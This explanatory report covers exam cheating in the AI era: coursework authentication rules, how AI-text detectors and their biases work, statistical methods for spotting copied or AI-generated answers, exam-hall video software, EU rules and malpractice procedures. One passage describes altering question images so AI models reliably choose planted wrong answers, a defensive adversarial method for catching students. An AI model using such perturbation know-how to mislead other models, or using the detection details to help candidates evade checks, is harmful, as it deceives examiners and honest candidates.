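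After finishing the work, the candidate signs a declaration that it is their own and unaided. "Unaided" is confusing in rules that allow AI research. The vocational exam board City & Guilds uses a clearer version of a July 2026 JCQ form, the *Declaration of authenticity* (2026). The candidate declares that the work is their own and that they have clearly acknowledged any AI use. The assessor confirms that they have taken all reasonable steps to ensure this, including steps against AI misuse. The exam board Pearson has also revised its signed sheets for English coursework, which schools must use from summer 2027, according to its *Updated non-examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications with coursework*.

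A teacher must know a candidate's usual standard well enough to judge whether the work is within the candidate's ability, then sign that it is solely the candidate's own. A teacher who can't confirm this must refuse the work and record a zero, which the candidate can appeal. This puts teachers in an awkward position, because they may have to give a zero to a student they have coached for two years. Exam boards can punish staff who knowingly accept inauthentic work or fail to check it.

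Some of JCQ's advice is also out of date. The rules in force since September 2026 still use ChatGPT 3.5, a 2022 model, as their example of how to cite an AI tool. The warning signs in the 2025 guidance include American spelling, invented references and no mention of recent events. These were common faults of early chatbots, but a student with a current model can avoid all of them. JCQ also suggests setting topical tasks that models trained on older data can't answer, but this doesn't help much now that chatbots search the web.

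### What Ofqual's cheating figures leave out

Ofqual's latest annual figures, in *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level*, show 5,025 proven cases of student malpractice in summer 2025, down 2.5% from 5,155 the year before. There were 17.5 million entries, with each exam paper or piece of coursework counted separately. *What are the consequences of cheating in GCSE, AS level*, by the law firm Doyle Clayton, reports that 4,735 students received a penalty, or 0.3% of the total.

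In *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham*, Bauckham (2026) wrote that almost half of the cases in the past three years involved phones or other devices in exam halls. He described the number of detected AI cases as "relatively low" but said teachers and school leaders were worried about the true extent.

The low number of official AI cases is not reassuring. According to Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), the figures cover only reported cases that ended in a penalty. JCQ lets schools deal with AI misuse themselves if they discover it before the candidate signs the declaration. If a teacher spots a chatbot's work in a draft and makes the student start again, the case is not included in the national figures. If schools checked drafts more carefully, the official number of AI cases could therefore fall even as teachers caught more of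 them.

Calculating a rate for coursework would require the number of coursework entries, not all 17.5 million entries, most of which are for written exams. That rate would still exclude every AI-written essay that the teacher didn't detect.

Ofqual can also estimate the extent of cheating by comparing candidates' marks in long essays with their exam marks. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss hears pupils confessions on AI* reported in March 2026 that the regulator was studying how the two relate. Suppose average essay marks rose by three points out of 100 while the same candidates' exam marks stayed level, and that an AI essay typically gained a cheat 30 points. That would be consistent with about one candidate in ten cheating. More help from teachers could have the same effect, so the comparison can't prove that AI is the cause, but it doesn't require catching or accusing individual candidates.

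### How AI-text detectors work, and when they fail

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The simplest kind runs the text through a language model and measures how well the model could have predicted each word. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and n is the number of words. The perplexity is 10 if every word had a probability of 1 in 10, and 40 if every word had a probability of 1 in 40. AI tends to choose likely words, so the detector treats a low perplexity as a sign of AI. Many newer detectors are models trained on large collections of human and AI texts, and can pick up subtler patterns.

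A short text gives the detector less evidence. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so the evidence from 250 words is about twice as noisy as that from 1,000. Editing also makes AI text harder to detect, because it replaces some of the predictable words. JCQ warns that detectors give AI text a lower score after a student has changed it, and that detectors' accuracy can depend on the writer's command of English.

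People writing in a second language often use common words and simple phrases, which can make their work look AI-written. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English test by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but very few essays by American schoolchildren.

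Detectors have improved since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on passages of under 50 words and on AI text that other software had reworded. The open-source detector did much worse. Schools therefore need to know which detector they are using. A detector that did well in 2025 may also be less accurate on text from the models of late 2026. Coursework is harder to classify when it mixes a student's own sentences with AI-written ones.

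If one essay in ten were AI-written, and a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 91% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. The figure was 8% in the earlier exam-hall example, which assumed that cheating was far less common. But for every 100,000 essays, the detector would still flag 900 honest candidates. If it wrongly flagged second-language writers more often than others, they would make up an unfair share of the 900.

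In two cases JCQ describes, schools and exam boards used AI detectors alongside other evidence. In one, an A level history teacher noticed passages that didn't match two candidates' usual writing. Detection software supported the suspicion, and both candidates admitted using a chatbot. In the other, a routine software check flagged unreferenced AI text in an independent research project. Reviewers then found further signs of AI, and the candidate declined to explain them.

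In a third case, an A level art candidate did research in their first language and used an AI tool to translate it into English for a sketchbook. The school estimated that AI had influenced 98% of the content, and the candidate got zero for the component. The candidate had broken the rule on translation, but the school's estimate couldn't show whether the ideas were the candidate's own.

JCQ suggests using more than one detector, but two detectors may wrongly flag the same plain, careful writers. Talking with the student about the essay is a more independent check.

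### What happened to 26,811 Chinese pupils' marks

The strongest evidence that unsupervised marks can stop measuring learning comes from a county in central China. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) tracked up to 30 months of marks for 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 at nine schools. Reported AI use rose from almost no pupils in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025.

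The pupils did their weekly homework on a digital platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment. They also sat closed-book exams every month, and some took the gaokao or the senior high school entrance exam. In a June 2025 survey, pupils reported when they had first used AI. Teachers had told them to look up the registration date in their apps rather than rely on memory.

The researchers used the same method as in the Indonesian exam study. They compared how each pupil's marks changed after the pupil started using AI with how marks changed over the same months among pupils who never used it.

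| Outcome for pupils who started using AI | Change |
|---|---|
| Homework marks after six months | Up 18% |
| Time per homework assignment | Down from 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly exam marks after six months | Down 20% |
| Gaokao marks after about two years | Down 18% |
| Senior high school entrance exam marks after about two years | Down 24% |

About 81% of AI users appeared to have the AI do their homework for them. They finished much faster than even the quickest pupils without AI and got high homework marks, but did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users also got higher homework marks, but did about as well as non-users in exams. The harm therefore seems to come from skipping the work rather than from using AI.

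These losses are very large for an education study. The fall in monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average marks, or roughly half that when measured within a single subject. Part of the fall may be due to pupils losing interest in school, which might lead them both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. The method can't rule this out. The start dates are also self-reported, and the study covers only one county in China. But the direction of the effect is consistent with an earlier randomised trial with about 1,000 Turkish pupils, which Strömberg and colleagues cite. In that trial, an AI tutor that gave direct answers improved practice marks but lowered maths exam marks by 17%.

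Candidates take coursework more seriously than homework, and teachers check it more closely, but the homework results still suggest what could happen to a grade that combines unsupervised work with an exam. Suppose the average pupil without AI scores 100 on both, while an AI user scores 118 on unsupervised work and 80 in the exam. If the unsupervised work counts for 20% of the grade, the AI user's total is 87.6. At 40% it is 95.2, which hides most of the loss. At about 53% the two pupils get the same total, even though the AI user has learned much less.

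### Comparing the alternatives

A school can supervise the writing, follow the work as it develops or question the candidate afterwards. Ofqual can make coursework count for less or abolish it. The table compares these options for a class of 20 with one long essay each. The times are rough estimates that assume five one-hour supervised writing sessions, three ten-minute draft checks per candidate or one ten-minute oral check per candidate.

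| Option | Extra teacher time | What a cheat can still do | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing sessions | 5 hours, mostly in lessons | Bring in or memorise AI-written notes | Slow writers and candidates who miss sessions |
| Drafts and version history | 10 hours | Use AI for the drafts too | Teachers, and candidates who write in one burst |
| Short oral check | 3 hours 20 minutes | Study the AI's essay beforehand | Anxious candidates and those who find speaking hard |
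| Half the coursework weight | None | Cheat as before, for half the gain | Candidates who do best in long projects |
| Exams only | None, and no essays to mark | Cheat in the exam hall | Candidates who do badly under time pressure |

Supervised writing offers the most security for the time it takes. Candidates can spend weeks on research and then write the essay in class, without the internet or their own devices, while the school locks the work away between sessions. The weak point is the notes candidates bring in. In one of JCQ's cases, a criminology candidate copied AI-written notes word for word into a supervised assessment. Limiting notes to one page of short points would make this much harder, and the teacher could collect the notes with the essay.

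England could start by requiring students to do some of the work for every essay under supervision. JCQ's *Instructions for conducting coursework* (2026) already requires some direct supervision for independent research projects and for Northern Ireland's A levels. The rules for England's A levels require only enough supervision for the teacher to authenticate the work, and the school decides how much that is.

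Drafts and version history (the record of changes that a word processor keeps) show how an essay developed. Bauckham has suggested more checkpoints at which a teacher reviews the work with the student and signs it off. These help a student who has misunderstood the question find out early, but they are less useful for preventing cheating, because AI can write a rough first draft as easily as a polished final one. If the version history shows 2,000 words added at once, the teacher has reason to ask about them, though an honest student may have written them in another program. Bauckham has also suggested more footnotes, which would help only if the teacher asked to see some of the sources.

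An oral check tests whether the candidate understands the essay. The teacher might ask what the candidate left out, or why they preferred one historian's explanation to another's. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) tells teachers who suspect AI to ask students to explain their thinking and describe how they worked. A candidate who has studied an AI essay thoroughly might pass, but would at least have learned the material. The check works best against candidates who learned nothing, and the Chinese results suggest that most AI users may be in this group.

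If teachers question only the candidates they suspect of using AI, the conversation becomes an accusation. Questioning everyone would be fairer, but at ten minutes per candidate, 100,000 essays would take nearly 17,000 hours of teachers' time. Questioning one candidate in four, picked at random, would take a quarter of that, or 50 minutes for a class of 20, and nobody would know in advance who had to explain their essay. A poor answer should lead to a second conversation or a short piece of supervised writing rather than an immediate zero, because some honest candidates freeze when questioned. Candidates who stammer, are deaf or speak English as a second language may need more time or written questions.

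Ofqual also tells school leaders to give teachers time to review coursework and talk to students, but it doesn't say how much time or who should pay for it. If the time comes out of lesson planning or marking, the whole class is worse off.

Lowering the weight of coursework costs schools nothing. If the essay counted for 10% instead of 20%, the cheat in the earlier example would gain three points instead of six. But an honest student would get half as much credit for the same weeks of work, and might put in less effort.

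Relying only on exams would remove this kind of cheating and save marking time. But the written exam would count for more, so candidates would have more to gain from smart glasses or a leaked paper. Grades would also no longer reflect whether a candidate can research a question over several weeks, a skill that universities value and timed papers can't measure. At a conference in March 2026, Bauckham said he had heard warnings against simply taking coursework out, because many students learn so much from it. That is a good reason to keep the task but a weaker reason to keep marking unsupervised work, since students who hand the task to an AI miss that learning anyway.

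Ofqual now seems ready to change the assessment itself. In July, Dyson (2026) reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that plans for written coursework would face "far more scrutiny" in the reformed qualifications. On 18 November, Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) announced that proposals to change coursework in A level history and the three A level English subjects would follow soon. Students could research those essays freely but write them under supervision, with oral checks for a random sample. This would keep most of the educational value and take about six hours of a teacher's time per class. A levels normally take two years, so candidates already partway through will probably finish under the present rules. Schools can introduce supervised sessions and short conversations for them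 now, because JCQ already recommends both.

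## Looking for cheating in answers, computer logs and video

After an exam, the exam body can still look for signs of cheating in its records. It has every candidate's answers, and many halls have video. Computer-based tests also log how long each answer took. The traditional statistical evidence of cheating is wrong answers that two candidates share. Cheating with a good AI model removes most of that evidence because the model makes so few mistakes.

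### Two candidates with the same wrong answers

An answer-similarity index measures how unlikely it is that two candidates' answers match by chance. Shared right answers are weak evidence of cheating, since any two well-prepared candidates will have many of them. A question usually has several wrong options, so choosing the same wrong answers is stronger evidence.

Suppose two candidates both got the same 20 questions wrong, and honest candidates who miss a question pick the same wrong option 40% of the time. The expected number of matches is 20 × 0.4, or 8. The chance of exactly k matches is

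P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. Adding the results for 17, 18, 19 and 20 gives 0.000047, so 17 or more matches occur by chance about 5 times in 100,000.

Real questions differ, and one with a very tempting wrong option produces more innocent matches. The generalized binomial test does the same sum with a separate chance for each question. Wollack's omega, which dates from 1997, estimates how likely a candidate of the suspected copier's ability was to choose each of the other person's answers. It then calculates

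ω = (M − E) ÷ S

where M is the number of matches, E the expected number and S the standard deviation. In the example S is √(20 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 2.19, so 17 matches give an omega of 4.1. Both methods normally include right answers too, but a match on an easy question raises E almost as much as M and so barely changes the result.

The weak point is the estimated chance of a match, which can be too low because classmates may share a misconception they learned from the same teacher. If their true chance of picking the same wrong option is 50%, they will reach 17 matches about 13 times in 10,000, which is 27 times as often as the exam body estimates.

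Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, tested several indices on 12 nationwide school exams in Colombia. For each exam they drew 100,000 pairs of pupils who couldn't have copied from each other because they sat in different rooms. They set every index to flag one innocent pair in 1,000. The best version of the omega index flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 per 1,000, depending on the exam, while another index flagged up to 2.6. That version of omega also detected more simulated copying than the other indices that kept false alarms near the target.

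### Comparing fewer people or requiring more matches

A probability of five in 100,000 can still produce false alarms, because 1,000 candidates make 499,500 pairs. If all those pairs resembled the one in the example, about 24 would reach 17 matches by chance. The table shows how the number of false alarms grows with the number of comparisons.

| Who is compared | Pairs | False alarms at 17 or more matches | False alarms at 19 or more |
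|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates an invigilator reported | 1 | 0.00005 | almost none |
| One room of 24 | 276 | 0.01 | almost none |
| All pairs among 1,000 candidates | 499,500 | 24 | 0.2 |
| 500,000 candidates, each only with others in a room of 24 | 5.75 million | 272 | 2 |
| All pairs among 500,000 candidates | 125 billion | 5.9 million | 43,000 |

An exam body should therefore compare candidates only within a room or where it already suspects particular people, or else set a far stricter threshold. Even comparing within rooms produces 272 false alarms in an exam of 500,000 people, so a national search needs a stricter threshold as well. Comparing all pairs nationwide won't work with only 20 shared errors, because about 1,400 innocent pairs would match on all 20.

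Staff need to suspect a pair of candidates before they run the statistics. If they search half a million pairs, find a striking match and only then discover that the two candidates know each other, they still have to judge that match as one of half a million comparisons.

Comparing answers within rooms won't find a ring that sends the same answers to customers in different cities. Staff who had a seized answer key could compare each candidate's answers with it and look for the key's mistakes. That takes 500,000 comparisons, instead of the 125 billion needed to compare every pair of candidates.

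Colombia's exam body has used these indices to find suspicious rooms, not to accuse individuals. As Romero and colleagues describe it, when the index flagged more than 60% of a room, everyone in the room had to retake the exam under stricter supervision. They recommend a correction for the number of comparisons, known as Benjamini-Hochberg. Staff list the m comparisons from least to most likely to have arisen by chance, and find the last one on the list for which

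p ≤ (i ÷ m) × p*

They then flag that comparison and all those above it. Here p is the probability of so many matches arising by chance, i is the position on the list, and p* is the largest acceptable share of false flags. A room of 24 has 552 comparisons if each candidate can be either the copier or the source. With p* at 1%, a single suspicious comparison is flagged only if its p is below 0.00002, but if 100 comparisons look suspicious, the limit for the hundredth is 0.0018. The method is therefore good at finding mass copying. It assumes that honest pupils' results are independent of one another, which is doubtful in a room of classmates.

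A resit is a mild response to suspected cheating in a school test, but it would be a serious burden in a national exam. Up to 40% of the candidates in a flagged room may not be flagged themselves, and they would have to resit too.

### What a good AI model does to shared mistakes

GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on the 2026 Suneung, so two candidates who copied all its answers would share no mistakes and would look like two excellent honest candidates. If a slightly weaker model got 176 of the 180 NEET-UG questions right, candidates who copied all its answers would share four mistakes. But if honest candidates who missed the same four questions had a 40% chance of choosing the same wrong option on each, they would match on all four 2.6% of the time (0.4^4). That is far too often for a match to be useful evidence.

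Weaker models make more mistakes, and different models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, and models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers. An exam body could therefore run several popular models on its new exam and look for candidates who made the same mistakes, without knowing which app anyone used.

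Suppose a candidate missed ten questions and chose the AI's wrong option every time. If AI users do this on 87% of the questions they miss and honest candidates on 40%, an AI user is about 2.2 times as likely as an honest candidate to produce one match, and about 2,400 times as likely to produce all ten. If one candidate in 1,000 cheats this way, the chance that this candidate used AI is about 70%. If the candidate had missed only four questions and matched the AI on all of them, the chance would be about 2%.

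That 70% depends heavily on how often honest candidates choose the same wrong answers as the AI. If 60% of honest candidates who miss a question choose the same wrong option as the AI, ten matches imply only a 4% chance of cheating. The exam body should estimate that rate from its own candidates' answers rather than guess it. Two strangers who secretly used the same app may also look as if they copied from each other.

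The exam body could instead try to make AI give predictable wrong answers. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) altered pictures in multiple-choice questions so slightly that students would still see the same question, but AI models tended to choose a particular wrong answer. On a 20-question assignment, their test caught at least 95% of students who copied AI answers without checking them, and wrongly flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. These figures depend partly on teachers' estimates of how often honest students would choose the planted answers.

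The method is for homework, where students upload the original image file. A photograph of a printed page, taken at an angle through smart glasses, would probably lose many of the tiny changes. If 500 of an exam's 500,000 candidates cheated, the method could flag 475 of them, but also about 400 honest people, even at 8 false alarms in 10,000. It would usually miss students who use AI for a few questions or who check its answers, and Braun and colleagues say it isn't meant to detect either group.

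### Easy questions wrong and hard ones right

Item response theory is a model of how a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty determine the answer. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the candidate's ability and b the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A candidate with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on an easy question with a difficulty of −1, and a 27% chance on a hard one with a difficulty of 2. Somebody who misses many easy questions and solves many hard ones fits this model badly.

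Person-fit statistics measure how far a candidate's answers depart from the expected pattern of getting easier questions right and harder ones wrong. One of the simplest, G, counts the pairs of questions in which the candidate got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. In a five-question test, a candidate who answers only the three easiest correctly has a G of 0. A candidate who answers only the three hardest correctly has a G of 6, because each of the two missed questions forms a pair with each of the three correct ones.

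Early chatbots' answers showed strange patterns of this kind. Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* (2024) describes how two researchers gave ChatGPT nearly 1,000 chemistry questions and compared its answers with past students' answers. ChatGPT sometimes missed all the easier questions and solved all the hard ones. The researchers reported that they could identify it with almost no false positives, even though its overall score looked like a student's.

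In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) tried four person-fit statistics, including G, on newer models. They used 22 chemistry questions that 931 high-school students had answered, and 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 examinees. They ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each. When AI supplied 5% of the responses, all three models had significantly worse fit than people on both tests.

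This is a difference between groups, and Strugatski and Alexandron don't report what share of AI users the method would catch or how many honest candidates it would wrongly flag. An exam body would need both figures before using the method. Every AI response came from a model that had answered the whole test, so a candidate who answered half the questions honestly would probably be harder to detect.

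When AI supplied 25% of the responses, most of the differences were no longer significant, because the AI's pattern had become part of the statistical norm. This shouldn't matter much in a supervised exam where few people cheat. A bigger problem is that learning disabilities can also produce a poor fit. Missing a whole topic because of several weeks' absence from school presumably can too.

The same group has since looked at which questions separate people from AI. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 to the three older models. For each question, it compared how likely people and AI with the same score on the other questions were to answer correctly. On a chemistry question about the conservation of matter, 98% of the AI responses were correct, compared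 with 48% of the students'. On a question that required reading an incomplete microscopic diagram, 48% of the AI responses and 92% of the students' were correct. AI also did relatively badly on questions with subtle wording or long calculations.

To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the AI responses with random samples of human ones and repeated the analysis 50 times. Their preferred method flagged no questions on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the runs. All three did a poor job of separating strong students from weak ones, so the researchers recommend leaving such questions out. These error rates apply to questions, so they don't show how often the method would flag an honest candidate.

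The newer models scored very high, which Zeinfeld and colleagues say may partly reflect exposure to the questions during training. High scores weaken the method whatever their cause. A candidate with a perfect score has a G of 0 because there are no missed questions to form a pair. South Korea's top tax accountant candidate answered 159 of 160 first-stage questions correctly, so his G could have been high only if the question he missed was easy. Person-fit statistics may still catch candidates who use weak or offline models, but not those who use the best ones.

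### Response times, clicks and changed answers

A computer-based test can record when a candidate opens a question, chooses an answer and changes it. Suppose a physics question takes most successful candidates 90 seconds. One candidate solves it in 12 seconds and is similarly fast on 20 other questions, but takes a normal time on the rest. All 21 questions later turn up in a leaked file. That pattern is better evidence of a leak than speed throughout the exam, which might just mean the candidate is fast.

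*Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) combines answers and response times in one model that looks for both leaked questions and the candidates who knew them. This is useful when an exam body suspects a leak but doesn't have the leaked file. The model attributes any unusual pattern to advance knowledge of the questions, although a candidate might simply be very good at one topic, so the paper advises caution in interpreting the results.

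Live help from AI would probably leave a different pattern of response times. Honest candidates spend longer on hard questions, while someone waiting for a device to photograph, solve and display each question may take about the same time on all of them. The Korean reporter who scored 90 in maths with AI glasses averaged 30 seconds a question. But a cheat who knows about the timing check can wait before answering, so the check is more likely to catch careless people than organised rings that have been warned.

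Changes to answers can also suggest cheating. If a candidate changes 25 answers in the last ten minutes and 23 go from wrong to right, a person should look at the log. It would be even stranger if several candidates in one room made the same changes within a minute of each other. The exam body should first find out how often honest candidates make such changes, because many people leave doubtful questions until the end.

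Some logs also record clicks. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2025) counted how often 52 students in a supervised classroom exam selected question text, right-clicked or left the exam page. These actions matter because some browser add-ons let an AI answer questions on the screen. The study then used software to group students with similar counts and compared the groups' scores. It is small and preliminary, and it looked for suspicious behaviour rather than confirmed cheating. An exam body with its own locked-down software could block all three actions, which would be better than counting them, but neither approach would detect a camera pointed at the screen.

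Paper exams such as NEET-UG, the Suneung and the gaokao have no such logs, but staff can still notice missing working, as in the Suneung smart-glasses case. Written answers can also share an unusual method. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) describes a case at Brown University in the United States, where many economics students proved a result with the same convoluted argument instead of the standard short one. ChatGPT gave the convoluted argument too. A shared method like this could remain useful evidence after shared mistakes have disappeared, though classmates may also have learned it from the same notes.

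### Sudden jumps in marks and unusual centres

The Brown students had taken their midterm exam at home and were not supposed to use books or AI. Their marks were unusually high, so the professor made the final exam supervised. Among the 59 students who completed the course, the average fell from 95.7 to 48.8. He concluded that at least 50 students in the original class of 86 had used AI.

Topaz and Bahl tested whether anxiety, a harder final or other innocent explanations could account for the scores. If so, students who did well in the midterm should still have tended to do better in the final, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7 between the two marks. The actual correlation was 0.06, so midterm marks barely predicted final marks. Classes simulated under those explanations almost never had results like those of the real class.

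That makes widespread cheating plausible, but a final exam on very different material could also explain why the two sets of marks were unrelated. The marks also don't show which students cheated, if any did. The professor's estimate of 50 is therefore less certain than the finding that the two exams measured different things.

A national exam body could compare its results with earlier supervised tests in the same way. If it used the comparison to flag individuals, it would again flag some honest ones, because there are so many candidates. Suppose honest candidates' marks differ from what a mock exam predicts with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 3 in 100,000 honest candidates would beat their prediction by 40 points or more, which is about 16 in 500,000. The real number would be higher, since some people are ill on the day of the mock or study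 very hard afterwards. A gap this large is a good reason to check the candidate's rough work and video, but not enough to cancel a result.

Comparing whole centres is more reliable because individual luck averages out, especially at large centres. If marks in an exam have a standard deviation of 100, the average at a centre with 25 candidates typically varies by about 20 marks through chance, compared with 5 marks at a centre with 400. A simple list of the highest averages will therefore contain many small, honest centres. The exam body should allow for size, compare each centre with its own past results and check whether it has many candidates from one strong school.

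Centre statistics can also show whether a safeguard works. In Colombia, far fewer pairs of pupils were suspicious when those in a room took different subjects at the same time, so that fewer neighbours had the same questions. The dates and schools also differed, so Romero and colleagues don't treat this as proof. But separating candidates with the same paper is cheap, and it prevents copying rather than detecting it afterwards.

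### What AI looks for in hall video

Video analysis software tracks people's positions and movements and flags those that match a list of suspicious behaviours. RFID世界网's *高考硬核防作弊！* (2026), a trade article that promotes one supplier, gives an unusually full list from China. For candidates it includes standing up, starting early, turning the head, picking up objects, and holding the hands under the desk with the head down. For invigilators it includes leaving fewer than two people in the room, standing in the wrong place and touching papers when they shouldn't.

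Chinese exam authorities used such systems in many places during the June 2026 gaokao. 新闻日日睇's *广州2448个高考考场实现AI探头全覆盖* (2026) reported that they covered all 2,448 exam rooms in Guangzhou and that people also watched online. When the software detects something unusual, it saves a clip from before and after the event for a human reviewer, according to CCTV's *各地运用多种科技手段严防作弊* (2026). In Hainan province, a teacher looks at the images first. If the teacher confirms the suspicion, a deputy chief examiner reviews it, and the chief examiner makes the final decision.

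Three human checks are a sensible protection against false alarms if the later reviewers don't just approve the first one's decision. Neither CCTV nor the trade article gives an error rate. The article says that older systems misread scenes with strong light behind the candidate and that difficult images now go to a larger model for a second check. It doesn't say how much this helps.

The error rate matters because reviewers have to watch the clips that the software flags. If each of Guangzhou's rooms held 30 candidates and the software wrongly flagged 1% of candidates in each paper, reviewers would have about 730 clips to watch. At one minute each, that is 12 hours of work, which a city can manage. The same error rate across all 12.9 million gaokao candidates would produce 129,000 clips per paper. Tired reviewers might then dismiss real cheating along with the false alarms.

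Cameras work best against older forms of cheating, such as copying from a neighbour or passing notes. They also help catch dishonest invigilators, who are unlikely to report themselves. They are much less effective against smart glasses. A Guangzhou exam official told CCTV that wearable devices are very well hidden and may require little hand movement. On video, a candidate who looks down at the paper and then writes appears the same whether the answer came from memory or from the glasses.

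Many honest candidates look at the ceiling while thinking, and some have tics or need to stretch. An invigilator who rushes over after every alert would disturb them, so reviewers should watch the clip before anyone approaches the candidate. The clip should include a note of any disability the candidate has told the exam body about.

An exam body could measure the software's errors with little extra work. Reviewers already decide which alerts are real, so it could publish the share they confirm. They could also watch a random sample of footage that the software didn't flag, to estimate how much visible cheating it misses. Neither figure would include cheating that the cameras can't see. Cameras may also deter cheating, but that is harder to measure, and in Romania the government combined them with a threat of punishment.

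### The European Union's rules for monitoring students

The EU's AI Act lists AI that monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that AI systems in education are regulated this closely because they can affect a person's education, career and ability to earn a living, and because badly designed ones can be intrusive or discriminate against women, disabled people or ethnic minorities.

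Video software like China's would clearly fall into this category if an exam body in the EU used it to detect cheating. A supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep technical records, state its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. An answer-similarity index is a less clear case. It is a fixed formula that staff apply after the exam, so it may not count as AI monitoring during a test.

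These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system on the market before the new date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

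Most exam bodies are public authorities, so one that buys a system in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could use it for more than two years before the duties apply. It could still require the supplier to provide error rates now, as a condition of the contract.

The EU bans AI that infers emotions in schools and other educational settings, except for medical or safety reasons, according to EPALE, an EU education platform. Software may look for a candidate who keeps turning round, but it may not flag one for looking anxious. Exam bodies lose very little by this ban, because almost everyone in an exam hall has a reason to look anxious.

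## Deciding cases and setting penalties

When an invigilator finds a phone, or software flags an odd set of answers, someone has to decide whether the candidate cheated and what the penalty should be. They often have little time because universities are waiting for the results. Wrongly clearing or penalising a candidate can give a university place to the wrong person.

### From the first report to the appeal

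JCQ's *Suspected Malpractice Policies and Procedures* (2025), the British exam boards' rules for 2025–26, allows anyone to report cheating, even anonymously. The head of the school must tell the exam board immediately, and the board decides who collects the evidence. The head or a senior teacher usually does this, and they must have no personal interest in the outcome.

The evidence can include a seating plan, video and signed statements in each witness's own words. The school normally keeps any banned item it finds and sends the board a copy or photograph. A phone needs more care than a sheet of notes because its owner may be able to delete what is on it. An invigilator should write down the time and seat, then seal the phone in a bag in front of the candidate and a colleague. Staff should let the police or a specialist examine the contents, since scrolling through a phone can alter the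 evidence and expose private messages.

The invigilator should also mark how far the candidate had got in the answer script, then let them finish, because an innocent candidate who is stopped cannot get the lost time back.

Before any decision, JCQ requires the school to tell the candidate about the allegation, the evidence for it and the possible penalties, and to allow time for a written reply. If the candidate is a child, the school keeps the parents informed. If the exam board itself interviews a child, an appropriate adult must be present but may not answer for the child. This matters because a frightened 16-year-old may admit to something they didn't do.

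A committee then decides the case. Nobody who gathered the evidence may take part in the decision, and the committee may see only evidence that the candidate has also seen. The candidate can't attend, which saves time but favours people who write well. One official can decide simple cases, and there are 14 days to ask for the full committee. When the case is against a candidate, only the school can ask. The school may prefer to let the matter drop, so it would be fairer to let candidates ask too. Every penalty can be appealed.

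An exam board can withhold a result until the case is over. This stops a candidate who cheated from taking a university place, but one who is cleared in October may already have missed the start of a course. The board could instead ask the university to hold a place open. South Korea reported just over 110 cases involving electronic devices at the 2026 Suneung, so its universities would have to hold very few places for these candidates.

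### How sure the exam body has to be

JCQ's committee must find it more likely than not that the candidate broke the rules, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. Criminal courts want much more certainty, though they rarely put a number on it. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times as likely it is to come from a cheat as from an honest candidate. Then

odds of guilt = starting odds × strength of the evidence

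In the earlier screening example, one candidate in 1,000 cheated, so the starting odds were 1 to 999. The check had a strength of 90 (90% divided by 1%), which gave the 8% chance of guilt. Suppose an invigilator also reports behaviour that is 50 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest candidate. The combined strength is then 4,500 (90 times 50), and the chance of guilt rises to 82%. That is enough for JCQ's committee, but a 95% chance would require a strength of about 19,000.

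If a committee punished 100 candidates who each had an 82% chance of being guilty, about 18 would be innocent. That might be acceptable if the penalty is a resit, but not if it is a ban of several years. The standard of proof should therefore rise with the penalty. When the evidence is inconclusive, JCQ's rules allow the board to refuse to accept the work or issue a result, and sometimes to give an estimated grade instead.

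If an invigilator starts watching a candidate because software flagged them, the invigilator's report is not fully independent of the flag, so multiplying the strengths of the two pieces of evidence would overstate the case against the candidate.

| Evidence | What it can prove alone | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Seized device | Possession, if the rules ban it | Photos, messages and times that show use |
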